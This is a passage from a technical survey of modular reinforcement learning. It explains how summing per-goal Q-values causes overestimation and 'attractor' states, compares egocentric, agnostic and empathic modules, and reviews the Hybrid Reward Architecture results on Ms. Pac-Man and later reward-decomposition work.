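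Q-values give the arbitrator more information than a recommendation from each module would. If north is best for food and south is best for safety, the arbitrator can see from the Q-values that east is almost as good for both, which it couldn't learn from the recommendations alone.

The whole agent's performance depends on the learning rule its modules use. Russell and Zimdars found that modules that learn with Sarsa reach the best policy for the combined task, while modules that learn with Q-learning lead to a suboptimal one. *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (Sprague and Ballard, 2003) presented an equivalent method in the same year, called GM-Sarsa(0), where GM stands for "greatest mass". It started from the premise that policies optimised separately may work badly when combined.

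Sarsa modules learn from the actions the arbitrator actually chooses, so when values are stored in tables, they match a monolithic Sarsa agent and reach the same optimum, provided that exploration gradually fades out. A Q-learning module updates as if it would choose every later action itself, which is false for at least one module whenever the modules disagree.

### The sum of maxima

Suppose the agent takes an action and lands in state s′. Q-learning module i moves its estimate towards rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b). The weighted sum of these targets is

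R + γ Σᵢ wᵢ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b)

A monolithic Q-learner with the same estimates would aim for

R + γ maxᵦ Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s′, b)

For any action b, the value Qᵢ(s′, b) is at most module i's own maximum. If no weight is negative, it follows that

Σᵢ wᵢ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b) ≥ maxᵦ Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s′, b)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every module with nonzero weight. Otherwise the summed target is too high, and the overestimate spreads back to the states that lead to s′. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studied how this affects an agent's behaviour. Because the overestimate arises where the modules disagree, the arbitrator tends to favour states in which no action is best for all of them.

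Singh and Cohn had earlier used the same fact in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes* to bound the value of a combined task. If no reward is negative, the best achievable value lies between the largest of the modules' optimal values and their sum. The lower bound holds because the agent can always serve one goal and ignore the rest. The value equals the sum when the goals never compete for actions.

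### Two goals and the option of waiting

In the smallest example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can achieve goal 1, achieve goal 2 or stay put. Let either goal pay 1 immediately and end the task. Staying put pays nothing and leaves both goals available. The most the agent can earn is 1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it should collect that at once. Q-learning modules converge to these values:

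| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Achieve goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each 0.9 would be correct if that module were in charge, because it could wait one step and then collect its reward. But the agent can't follow both modules' plans, so the 1.8 adds up two futures that exclude each other. Because the values are the same at every step, the arbitrator keeps choosing to stay put, and the agent never earns a reward.

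More training won't help, since both modules have already converged. Laroche and colleagues compare the situation to Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot decide. Breaking the tie at random would save the donkey, but it makes no difference here because waiting scores strictly higher than the other options.

Changing the weights does little to fix this either. If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂ after weighting, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. At γ = 0.9, it pursues a goal only if that goal is worth at least nine times as much as the other. Below γ = 0.5, it always acts, whatever the weights.

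### Three fruits and a wall

The same thing happens when the task continues after the first goal and the agent could achieve every goal in turn. For example, an agent could be on a grid with a wall directly to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit gives a reward of 1 and has its own module. A fruit d steps away has a value of γᵈ⁻¹, so each of these has a value of γ.

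Walking into the wall wastes a step and leaves the three fruits where they were. A step north brings one fruit within a single step and leaves the other two three steps away. The summed values are

south, into the wall: 3γ²

north, east or west: γ + 2γ³

The agent moves into the wall if 3γ² > γ + 2γ³, which rearranges to (2γ − 1)(γ − 1) < 0 and holds for every γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, moving into the wall has a value of 2.43 and a step towards a fruit has a value of 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. At γ = 0.4, the values are 0.48 and 0.53, so the agent steps towards a fruit.

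At γ = 0.9, the most the agent can actually earn is 0.9 + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹ ≈ 1.88, because it can eat one fruit on the second step and needs four more steps to reach each of the others. Singh and Cohn's bounds are 0.9 and 2.7. Both scores in the agent's comparison are therefore too high, but the score for wasting a step is inflated more, because it still counts all three fruits as if the agent could go straight to each one.

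### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if

maxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) < γ Σᵢ wᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

where the maximum on the left leaves out any action that keeps the agent in place. The right-hand side is the summed value of doing nothing for one step. In an attractor, then, the arbitrator prefers doing nothing to every real action, and it will stay if it can.

An agent caught this way may still move, wandering around a group of similar states without ever leaving to achieve anything. An attractor is harmless if no action lets the agent remain there. For example, the four-fruit version of the grid, with a fruit in every direction and no wall, is an attractor for any γ above 1/3, but it is harmless because the agent has to move.

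One condition that rules attractors out is that no action is ever worse for a module than wasting a step:

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s, b) for every state s and action a

Laroche and colleagues call a module progressive if it gives no action a lower value than standing still for one step. An attractor is a state where the modules' summed values rank standing still above every other action, so there are none if every module is progressive. Scheduling can meet this condition because working on one job only delays the others. Navigation can't, because a step towards one target is often a step away from another, which is worse than standing still. Tasks that end with some goals unfinished also fail the condition.

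For navigation there is a condition on the discount factor. Assume that moves have certain outcomes, that the agent can undo any move on the next step, and that no reward is negative. Sort the modules by their favourite action, and let G be the largest total value behind any one action and H the total value behind all the others. If the agent takes the most popular action, its supporters keep their full value G. The other modules lose at most two steps, one for the move and one for undoing it, so they keep at least γ²H. Doing nothing is worth γ(G + H). The popular action is at least as good if

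G + γ²H ≥ γ(G + H), which simplifies to G ≥ γH

With |A| actions, H is at most (|A| − 1)G, so there is no attractor if γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1). With four moves, that limit is 1/3. But an agent can only get stuck in place if one of the moves leaves it where it is. Only three moves then change its position, which raises the limit to 1/2. This matches the fruit example.

The absence of attractors guarantees only that the agent keeps making progress. The parcel robot has no attractors. With equal weights, charging when the battery is low scores 4.5, the same as a wasted step, and delivering when it is full scores 5. But the robot's summed values are still nearly twice what it can earn.

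The fault also appears in grids that weren't designed to show it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained an agent with separate Q-learning modules on a small map with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where reaching a treasure ends the episode. The agent walked to the square next to the treasure and then pushed against the wall until time ran out. The separate values showed that taking the treasure would end the episode and forfeit the gold, while one more step against the wall kept both available, by the modules' estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of delay lowers the treasure module's value by just 1%, so even a small estimated value for the gold gives waiting the higher total.

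### Agreement now and disagreement later

Disagreement can also mislead the agent without stopping it. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid with two tasks. In one corner, each task has its own squares, which give a reward of 1 for that task and 0 for the other. Squares in the opposite corner give 0.75 for both. With equal weights, a separate square is worth 0.5 per step and a shared one 0.75, so the agent should go to the shared corner. But each task alone earns more in the first corner, so the modules favor the same actions on the way there and different ones only on arrival. Adding their values worked poorly.

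When one task rewarded going left and the other rewarded going right, the summed agent failed to commit to either direction. It worked well when the tasks rewarded going left and going up, which a single diagonal move can serve.

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) shows that, for two modules whose policies keep some randomness, adding their values overestimates the true value by at most a measure of how far the policies diverge, now and in later states. The bound is probably loose. It is also uninformative for ordinary Q-learning modules, because two deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical. Still, it supports a rough rule that summing is safest when each module has many good actions of similar value.

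### Three assumptions about later actions

A module's values always depend on some assumption about what the agent will do next. Laroche and colleagues compare three. Egocentric modules, which learn by Q-learning, assume that the agent will do what is best for their own goal. Agnostic modules assume that it will act at random. Empathic modules assume that it will do what the arbitrator prefers. Only one term in the update changes:

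egocentric: rᵢ + γ maxᵦ Qᵢ(s′, b)

agnostic: rᵢ + γ × (the average of Qᵢ(s′, b) over all actions b)

empathic: rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, b*), where b* has the largest Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s′, b)

The next table shows the value of waiting in the two-goal example under each assumption. Reaching either goal still scores 1. For the empathic modules, we assume the arbitrator breaks ties in favour of goal 1.

| Assumption | Waiting, module 1 | Waiting, module 2 | Sum | Result |
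|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Waits forever |
| Agnostic | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | Achieves a goal |
| Empathic | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Achieves a goal |

Agnostic modules have no attractors. Their combined values are the true values of a single policy that acts at random, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Choosing the best action by these values is better than acting at random, but it may be far from optimal, especially near danger. On a bridge where half of all moves lead over the edge, a random walker has one chance in 32 of surviving five steps, so an agnostic module gives the crossing a very low value even if the arbitrator would never step sideways. Random-policy values have nevertheless worked well on Ms. Pac-Man.

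Empathic modules are optimal if every module sees the full state. To prove it, write Q for the weighted sum Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ and add up the modules' values once they have settled:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s′, b*) ] = E[ R + γ Q(s′, b*) ] = E[ R + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) ]

The last step follows because b* is defined as the action with the largest sum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation, which the optimal values satisfy. This equation has only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so the summed values must be the optimal ones.

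Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that learning converges when the values are stored in tables, under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The total of the modules' values converges because it follows an ordinary Q-learning update. Convergence is harder to prove for the separate values, because the policy they evaluate keeps changing. But after a finite number of updates, they also begin to converge to their correct values.

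Their algorithm also clarifies how Sarsa differs from Q-learning. It is off-policy and can learn from exploratory data, yet it doesn't have the egocentric fault. That fault depends on whose future actions the module evaluates, not on where the data come from. Sarsa learns only an approximation of the right policy while the agent explores, because its values include the losses from random moves. In the treasure grid, both Sarsa and the off-policy empathic method learned the optimal route.

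When empathic modules use tables and see the full state, they choose exactly the same actions as a monolithic Q-learner, so splitting the reward doesn't speed up learning. Learning speeds up when each module ignores most of the state, but then the proof behind the guarantee fails. A fruit module that doesn't see the ghosts can't reliably predict the arbitrator's next action. It has to estimate that action from its own part of the state, and the same local situation will sometimes lead to one action and sometimes to another. The sum of the modules' values then no longer satisfies the optimality equation, and convergence isn't guaranteed either.

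Egocentric and agnostic modules don't have this problem, provided that the next local state depends only on the current local state and the action. Their assumptions about later actions depend only on the module itself, so each module can be solved separately. An egocentric module with a reduced state will reliably converge, though the sum of the modules' values may be wrong. An empathic module has the correct target but isn't guaranteed to converge to it.

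### Pac-Boy

Laroche and colleagues compared the assumptions on Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man in an 11-by-11 maze with 76 open positions. The player always starts in the same place, and each of the other 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit. Eating a fruit gives a reward of 1, and touching either of two randomly moving ghosts gives −10. Bumping into a wall has no effect. The game ends when the last fruit is eaten or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5, while random play scores about −80.

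The game has roughly 10²⁸ states, too many for a table. The modular agents had one module per possible fruit, each with a table for the player's 76 positions, and one module per ghost, each with a table for the 5,776 combinations of player and ghost positions. About 40 modules were active at the start of a typical game. Training ran for a million steps.

| Agent | Discount factor | Behaviour after training |
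|---|---|---|
| Monolithic, linear | not stated | Lowest scores of the six |
| Monolithic, deep network (DQN) | not stated | Far from optimal, and sometimes ran into ghosts |
| Egocentric modules | 0.9 | Barely better than the linear agent |
| Egocentric modules | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Agnostic modules | 0.9 | Good, but rarely ate every fruit |
| Empathic modules | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood still. It moved only when a ghost came close, and it dodged perfectly. So the modules had learned their own tasks well, and the failure came from adding up their values.

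The same modules did very well with a discount factor of 0.4, which is between the strict limit of 1/3 and the relaxed limit of 1/2. Technically, neither limit applies, because the ghosts bring negative rewards. At 0.4, a fruit six steps away is worth only 0.01, so the agent heads for the nearest fruit, which works well for clearing this maze. It learned slightly faster than the empathic agent and finished games about 20 steps sooner. The agnostic agent avoided the last fruits because the ghost penalties outweighed them even at a distance, and the empathic agent had some difficulty with the last fruits too.

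The comparison with the monolithic agents is less informative. The linear agent is a reasonable control because it had exactly the same inputs as the modules. But the deep network trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, the standard range, so it lost no more reward by hitting a ghost than by missing a fruit. That alone could explain some of the collisions.

A small discount factor can cure the problem, but it makes distant fruits hard for the egocentric agent to detect when rewards are noisy. Laroche and colleagues tested the effect of noise by adding it to every module's reward at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. The empathic agent did better with the larger noise than the egocentric agent did with the smaller, even though the larger noise had 100 times the variance. At γ = 0.4, a fruit six steps away is worth about as much as the smaller noise level. At γ =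 0.9, its value doesn't fall that low until it is about 45 steps away. The researchers expect similar trouble when outcomes are random or the modules' states are only approximate.

A small discount factor also changes the task. It suits a game in which the nearest fruit is usually the right one, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that must cross a building to reach its charger.

### Easier values to learn

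Egocentric values have another advantage besides small tables. In a separate experiment, Laroche and colleagues put five fruits on a five-by-five grid and trained identical networks to predict values from only 1,000 examples. They supplied the correct targets, so the networks didn't have to discover a policy. One target was the optimal return, which depends on the best of the 120 possible orders for visiting the fruits. The egocentric target just adds up a discounted distance to each fruit.

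With perfect predictions, the true return led to much better play, but with networks trained on 1,000 examples, the egocentric target gave better play. Predicting the five terms separately sped up learning further. The egocentric target's advantage tended to disappear as the discount factor approached 1 and attractors dominated play. So a network may play better with an inaccurate objective it can learn than with an accurate one it can't, which is part of why designers kept using egocentric modules after 2003.

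Juozapaitis and colleagues had less success with deep networks in Lunar Lander. Their egocentric agent got steadily worse and learned to crash, apparently because crashing ended the penalties for fuel, speed and tilt. The networks also predicted large positive values for rewards that are never positive. The researchers traced this to small errors early in training, which the updates then amplified. The crashes are therefore weaker evidence against egocentric planning than the results from the treasure grid, where the researchers could calculate the correct values. There, the egocentric values were far from those of the policy the agent followed, so explanations based on them would describe events that weren't going to happen.

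### Reuse or correctness

An egocentric module's values describe the best the agent could do for one goal, regardless of the weights, so the owner can change the weights, remove a module or add one from another agent without retraining anything. After the weights change, empathic and Sarsa values still describe the policy that the arbitrator followed under the old weights.

A small example shows what can go wrong. An agent at a junction can go left and earn a reward of 1 for goal 1, or go right into a room where it can earn either 0.5 for goal 1 or 1 for goal 2. Any reward ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. At first only goal 1 has weight, so the agent goes left, and if it strayed into the room it would take the 0.5. Then the owner changes the weights to 0.2 for goal 1 and 0.8 for goal 2. The best plan is now to go right and take the reward for goal 2, which is worth 0.8 × 0.9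 = 0.72.

| Modules | Left | Right | Choice after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.2 | 0.81 | Right |
| Agnostic | 0.2 | 0.41 | Right |
| Empathic or Sarsa, before relearning | 0.2 | 0.09 | Left |

Under the old policy the agent would never have collected goal 2 in the room, so the on-policy value of going right doesn't include that goal's reward. The agent is still guaranteed to do no worse than under its old policy, but it misses most of what it could now gain. The egocentric modules find the right plan at once, although 0.81 overstates its value. In the two-goal example, the same overestimation stopped the agent altogether.

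Agnostic values also stay valid when the weights change, because the random policy they assume does not depend on what the owner wants. They avoid both stale values and attractors, but make the agent excessively cautious near danger.

The stale values matter more when the weights change often and relearning is difficult. A Sarsa module needs fresh experience under the new arbitrator to relearn. The off-policy empathic method can relearn from old recordings, as long as they contain each goal's separate reward and cover the actions that have become relevant. This takes computation but no further trial and error on a real robot.

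Some methods keep the reusable values without relying on their sum. Hunt and colleagues learn a correction for the future disagreement between modules. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026) drops the sum altogether and has copies of a single policy, one per current objective, bid for control of the next action. Each copy receives a penalty proportional to its bid, which discourages bids that overstate an objective's urgency.

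Singh and Cohn start planning from the separate solutions, which give upper and lower bounds on the value of each combined state. Their algorithm tightens these bounds step by step and discards an action as soon as its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound. On a grid with food and a predator, choosing actions by the separate values did much worse than the best policy. The algorithm reached that policy with a fifth to a quarter of the updates that planning from scratch required. But it needs a full model of how actions change the world, and it must replan for each new combination of goals.

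## Ms. Pac-Man split into many small value functions

Pac-Boy had one maze and two ghosts that moved at random. The Atari 2600 game Ms. Pac-Man has four mazes, four ghosts, bonus fruits worth up to 5,000 points, and power pellets that briefly turn the ghosts blue and edible. By early 2017, the best published agent scored 6,673 points from the normal start, compared with 15,693 for a human tester. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Pac-Boy, gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own module and added up the modules' values to choose a move. Their agent, HRA, scored 25,304.

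They deliberately gave up optimality for values that were easier to learn. An agent only needs values that rank its actions well, and very different value functions can produce the same ranking.

### One network trained in two ways

The cleanest evidence for HRA comes from a small fruit-collecting task. The agent starts at a random position on a 10-by-10 grid, where five of ten possible locations each hold a fruit worth 1 point. An episode ends when the agent has eaten all five fruits or after 300 steps.

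Van Seijen and colleagues built a network with 110 inputs (100 for the agent's position and 10 for the fruits), a hidden layer, and ten modules, one for each fruit, that each output a value for every move. A final layer with fixed weights adds up these outputs. DQN, the standard deep version of Q-learning, trains this network by comparing the final sum with the total reward. HRA trains it by comparing each module's output with the reward from that module's fruit.

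The researchers tried each method with two targets: the value of acting optimally (for HRA, each module's own optimum) and the value of moving at random. HRA did better with the random-movement target and DQN with the optimal one. The best version of HRA clearly beat the best version of DQN.

Under a random policy, the ten separate values add up to the value of the total reward. HRA and DQN therefore had the same function to learn when both used the random-policy target, and they used the same network. DQN did worse with that target than with its usual one, so an easier target cannot explain HRA's lead. HRA probably did better because its training signal identifies which fruit earned the reward. However, the researchers tuned the step size and discount factor separately for each method, so other explanations are possible.

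They then added three pieces of knowledge about the task, one after another.

| Version | What the designer added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HRA+1 | Each module receives only the agent's position and its own fruit | Better than HRA |
| DQN+1 | The same restricted network, trained on the total | Worse than DQN |
| HRA+2 | A module has value 0 once its fruit is gone | Much better again |
| HRA+3 | Modules learn to reach all ten locations, with or without a fruit | Better still |

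The full input has about 64,000 possible combinations, while a module in HRA+1 has only 200. The same restriction probably worsened DQN's results because the best total depends on the order in which the agent visits the fruits, which a sum of one-fruit terms can't express. In HRA+2, each module only has to learn values for the 100 positions, so the researchers removed the hidden layer, which turned the network into an exact table. HRA+3 makes better use of the data because its modules learn the way to a location, which they can do from every step. An ordinary module often has nothing to learn, since only half of the locations hold a fruit in any episode.

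### From 10⁷⁷ states to about a thousand

For Ms. Pac-Man, a program written by the researchers first extracts the position of every object from the screen. It produces 11 grids of 40 by 40 cells: one each for Ms. Pac-Man, the four ghosts, the four blue ghosts and the fruit, and one for all the pellets. Van Seijen and colleagues estimate that there are about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. A rough count gives the same figure. Ten objects that can each be in any of 1,600 cells have about 10³² arrangements, and 150 pellets, each eaten or not, multiply that by about 10⁴⁵. Most of these combinations can't occur, since no ghost is dangerous and edible at once, but the pellets alone have too many combinations for a table that stores a value for each input.

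Reaching one particular position is a much smaller problem because it depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction, which have about 950 combinations in each maze. HRA learns a separate value function for reaching each position it discovers, which comes to close to 1,800 functions across the four mazes. Together they fill a table with about 14 million entries.

Each value function is tied to a location, and an object's module uses the one for the object's current location. A pellet's module takes the values for reaching the pellet's location and multiplies them by 10, the points for a pellet. When a ghost moves, its module switches to the values for the new location. Learning is fast because what the agent learns about reaching a corner applies to any object that later appears there. However, no module predicts where a ghost will go next. The agent treats each ghost as a fixed hazard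 at its current position and recalculates after every move.

The location values assume random movement, as in the fruit task. This is the agnostic assumption from Pac-Boy, which avoids attractors.

### When fear of ghosts outweighed the last pellets

In the game, the only penalty for touching a ghost is losing a life. Van Seijen and colleagues added another and settled on a multiplier of −1,000, which they found to be a fair balance between scoring and staying alive. The other multipliers were 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit and 1,000 for a blue ghost. The 1,800 value functions could be learned without weights, but the arbitrator needed them, and the researchers chose them by hand.

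At first the agent repeated the same bad route in every game. To vary the openings, the researchers added a module that outputs random values between 0 and 20 for the first 50 steps. Scores rose quickly to about 10,000 but then began to fall. In recorded games, the agent had trouble finishing levels. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost values outweighed the pellet values, and the problem got worse as the agent learned more.

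This happens because the pellet multipliers add up to 1,500 when the maze has 150 pellets but only 30 when three are left, while the four ghost multipliers add up to −4,000 throughout. The decline during training probably happened because location values start at zero and spread outwards with experience. The agent therefore responds only to nearby ghosts at first, and to ghosts across the maze once trained. The agnostic agent in Pac-Boy had avoided the last fruits for a similar reason.

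To remedy this, the researchers normalised the summed values of everything that earns points to a range of 0 to 1, and changed the ghost multiplier to −10. Suppose one pellet is left, and its location values are 0.05 for a step towards it and 0.04 for a step away. A distant ghost lies in the same direction, with values of 0.002 and 0.001 for the same two steps. The table shows how much a step towards the pellet gains and loses compared with a step away, assuming the normalisation divides the point values by the largest one.

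| | Gain from the pellet | Loss from the ghost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multipliers | 0.1 | 1 | Away |
| Normalised points, ghost at −10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Towards |

If the ghost were close, with values of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss under the new rule would be 4 and the agent would still flee.

After this change, the last pellet influences the agent's choice of move as much as a full maze of pellets does. The effective weight on points therefore varies with the state, and the total is no longer the value of any single reward. This means the guarantee against attractors doesn't strictly apply, but in practice the scores kept growing. A second exploration module, which gave a bonus to moves the agent had rarely tried in a given state, sped up learning further.

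### Scores from two kinds of start

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so an agent can do well by learning one good route. Researchers use two kinds of test to discourage this. In the first, the agent does nothing for a random number of steps at the start of the game, usually up to 30. Ms. Pac-Man's opening inactive period is longer than that, so the agent still has a fixed start in every game. In the second, the agent takes over a human player's game at a random point.

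| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 308 | 198 |
| A3C, raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, object channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier result | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA lost only 6% of its score when it had to take over from a human player, so it had learned much more than a fixed route. A3C, an on-policy actor-critic method, lost about three quarters of its score. A3C trained on 800 million frames and HRA on about 150 million.

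The researchers included A3C with object channels to check whether HRA won because it was given the objects' positions. A3C received nearly the same grids, with the four ghosts merged into one channel and the four blue ghosts into another, and hardly improved. The positions alone therefore don't explain HRA's win, but its designers had also built in the knowledge that each object matters through its location, that Ms. Pac-Man's own position and direction are enough to find the way there, and that each maze needs its own set of values. They had added the ghost penalty and the exploration modules as well. A fairer control would have been a single learner that received the same 1,800 location values as inputs. Without that control, the game scores show only that the whole package worked, and the evidence for separate training signals has to come from the fruit task.

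### The 999,990-point run

In a final experiment, the researchers exploited the fixed start by adding a module that recorded every sequence of actions that completed a level without losing a life. When the agent reached the same level again, the module gave the recorded actions such high values that the arbitrator always chose them. The agent reached the maximum score of 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 episodes. The counter returns to zero at a million.

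Gizmodo's *Microsoft's AI Just Shattered the Ms. Pac-Man High Score* described this as a perfect game and compared it with the human record of 933,580. That record is for the arcade version, but the agent played the Atari 2600 version. Van Seijen and colleagues give a human record of 266,330 for that version. They also state that the memory module does not generalise. Finding a safe way through each level once was an achievement for HRA, but after that the agent replayed a recording. The score of 23,770 from random starts is a better measure of how well it could play.

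### Single-reward agents since 2017

Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that deep reinforcement learning struggled with Ms. Pac-Man because its optimal value function is too complex to compress into a simple representation. Agents with a single reward have since done much better. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports a score of 243,401 for MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game. That is nearly ten times HRA's score from the same kind of start. An earlier single-reward agent, R2D2, scored 42,282 in the same comparison, and *Agent57* (2020) reports about 64,000 for its agent. These newer tables list the human tester's score as 6,952, less than half the figure used to evaluate HRA, but HRA beats both.

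HRA looks better when training is limited. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compares agents after 200 million frames and reports scores of 51,310 for MuZero, 24,079 for Dreamer and 7,041 for PPO. With 150 million frames and a great deal of help from its designers, HRA roughly matched Dreamer, a general-purpose agent from six years later. The comparison is approximate because the tests differ. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists Dreamer's Atari scores among results with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one. This makes play harder and would ruin a memorised sequence.

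HRA's decomposition was one way to handle the game's complexity. Larger-scale learning with a single reward was another, and it needed no list of objects and could be used on other games without redesign.

### Splitting the reward but not the screen

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later tested whether splitting the reward helps agents that learn from pixels, without a map. The tests used six Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, where the points for ghosts were separated from the points for pellets. The paper's agent, MD3QN, predicts the joint distribution of the returns from all the sources, so it can learn, for example, that two rewards tend to arrive together. It matched or beat HRA on all six games, but on several it did no better than MMDQN, which predicts only the distribution of the total return.

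The HRA agent in these tests differed from the 2017 version in two ways. It used egocentric modules instead of random-policy values, and every module received the whole screen. Splitting the reward like this gives the agent more informative feedback but doesn't make any module's problem smaller. The modest results suggest that much of HRA's success in 2017 came from its small state spaces.

More detailed predictions did not clearly help either. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, trained agents on the same six games with several ways of comparing predicted and observed returns. Agents trained with one method played very well, even though that method had predicted return distributions poorly in simpler tests. They suggest that good play depends mainly on predicting the average return accurately.

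Theoretical work has also moved away from the kind of values HRA learns. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) prove that tabular empathic modules still reach the optimal total when each module stores its values on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one. They propose separate modules for small and large rewards in Ms. Pac-Man, but warn that a small error in a heavily weighted module can outweigh the other modules' contributions. Their Atari experiments used a simpler split, with one module for positive rewards and one for negative.

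Separate value functions have helped more clearly when the reward has many terms. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an agent to learn skills that each control a different part of its surroundings. Summing the reward terms made the signal very noisy, and learning one value function per part was faster and more stable. *SLAC* (2025) is closer to HRA because it also restricts each value function's inputs. It trains real robots with one value function per reward term, and each function receives only the parts of the action that affect its term. This prevents it from learning accidental correlations with irrelevant movements.

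*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to image generators. In its experiments, a critic with a separate output for each of three rewards did better on all three than a critic with one shared output. The separate outputs shared most of their network, so, as in the fruit task, separate training signals helped even though the inputs were no smaller.

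### Learning how to split the reward

A designer can list the pellets and ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man as separate sources of reward, but many tasks provide only a total reward. There are endless ways to divide a total, and most are useless. For instance, giving each of two modules half of every reward leaves both with the original problem.

Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for a division in which pursuing one part does not also collect the others. A network assigns each module a share of the reward in every state. Write Uᵢⱼ for the value of reward i under the policy that is best for reward j. Apart from some weights on the terms, training maximises

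Σᵢ Uᵢᵢ − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢⱼ

The first sum favours rewards that each module's own policy can collect, and the second penalises rewards that other modules' policies collect by accident. If two modules each get half of every reward, the same policy is best for both, so all four values are equal and the score is zero. On a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner, the method gave each module half of the grid with two modules, and one corner with four.

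Sometimes a learned reward shrank to zero early in training. The policy trained on it then had nothing to learn from, and without a competent policy the reward couldn't recover. This resembles the coupling in the two-goal bandit. Grimm and Singh made the problem much rarer by giving extra weight to whichever reward was doing worst. Their method has to repeatedly restart the environment from the same state, which is possible in a simulator but rarely elsewhere.

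In *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed the need for restarts. They modified Rainbow, a strong single-reward agent, to predict two or three partial returns and add them up. Only the total has to match the rewards received, so the agent can learn its own split. An extra training term favours splits in which the best action for one part and the best action for another lead to different predictions. Because the agent still picks its next action using the total, differences between the parts' best actions don't inflate the values as they do with egocentric modules.

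On six Atari games, averaged over three runs each, the modified agent did significantly better than Rainbow. Removing the extra term clearly changed the results, which suggests that the split itself was useful. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and must surface for oxygen, one part came to represent surfacing and rescue, and the other shooting. When the shooting part controlled the submarine alone, it attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen.

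## Agents that must keep four needs satisfied

An animal's goals recur after they are met, unlike the goal of eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and looking for water usually means neglecting food for a while. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) directly compares the two designs on this problem. A monolithic agent and a modular agent, with the same number of parameters, each had to keep four internal levels near their targets in the same small world. The modular agent did better in every comparison, but the two agents had different objectives, which makes the result harder to interpret.

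### Rewarding the reduction of a need

Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as body temperature, around a set point. Keramati and Gutkin developed a theory that turns it into a reward, which they set out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They define the drive, D, as a measure of how far all the internal levels are from their set points. The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

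r = D(before) − D(after)

A hungry agent gains reward by eating but loses reward if it eats past its set point. The designer doesn't have to assign food a fixed reward, because the reward depends on how hungry the agent is.

Over a long life, most of these rewards cancel out. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, writes out the discounted sum for an episode of limited length. For a life that never ends, the same steps give

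Σₜ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on add up to 1, so the total reward is the present drive minus a weighted average of future drives. An agent that maximises reward therefore keeps its future drives low. This depends on discounting. With γ = 1 and a finite life, the total is the first drive minus the last, so an agent could go hungry for most of its life without reducing its total reward, provided it ate at the end.

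Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents with a single need, each starting 30 units from the set point. Over 1,500 trials, the average level moved to the set point, and no agent's level was ever more than 61 units from it. However, a single need involves no conflict, and the theory leaves open whether one learner or several should handle many needs.

### One life of 30,000 steps

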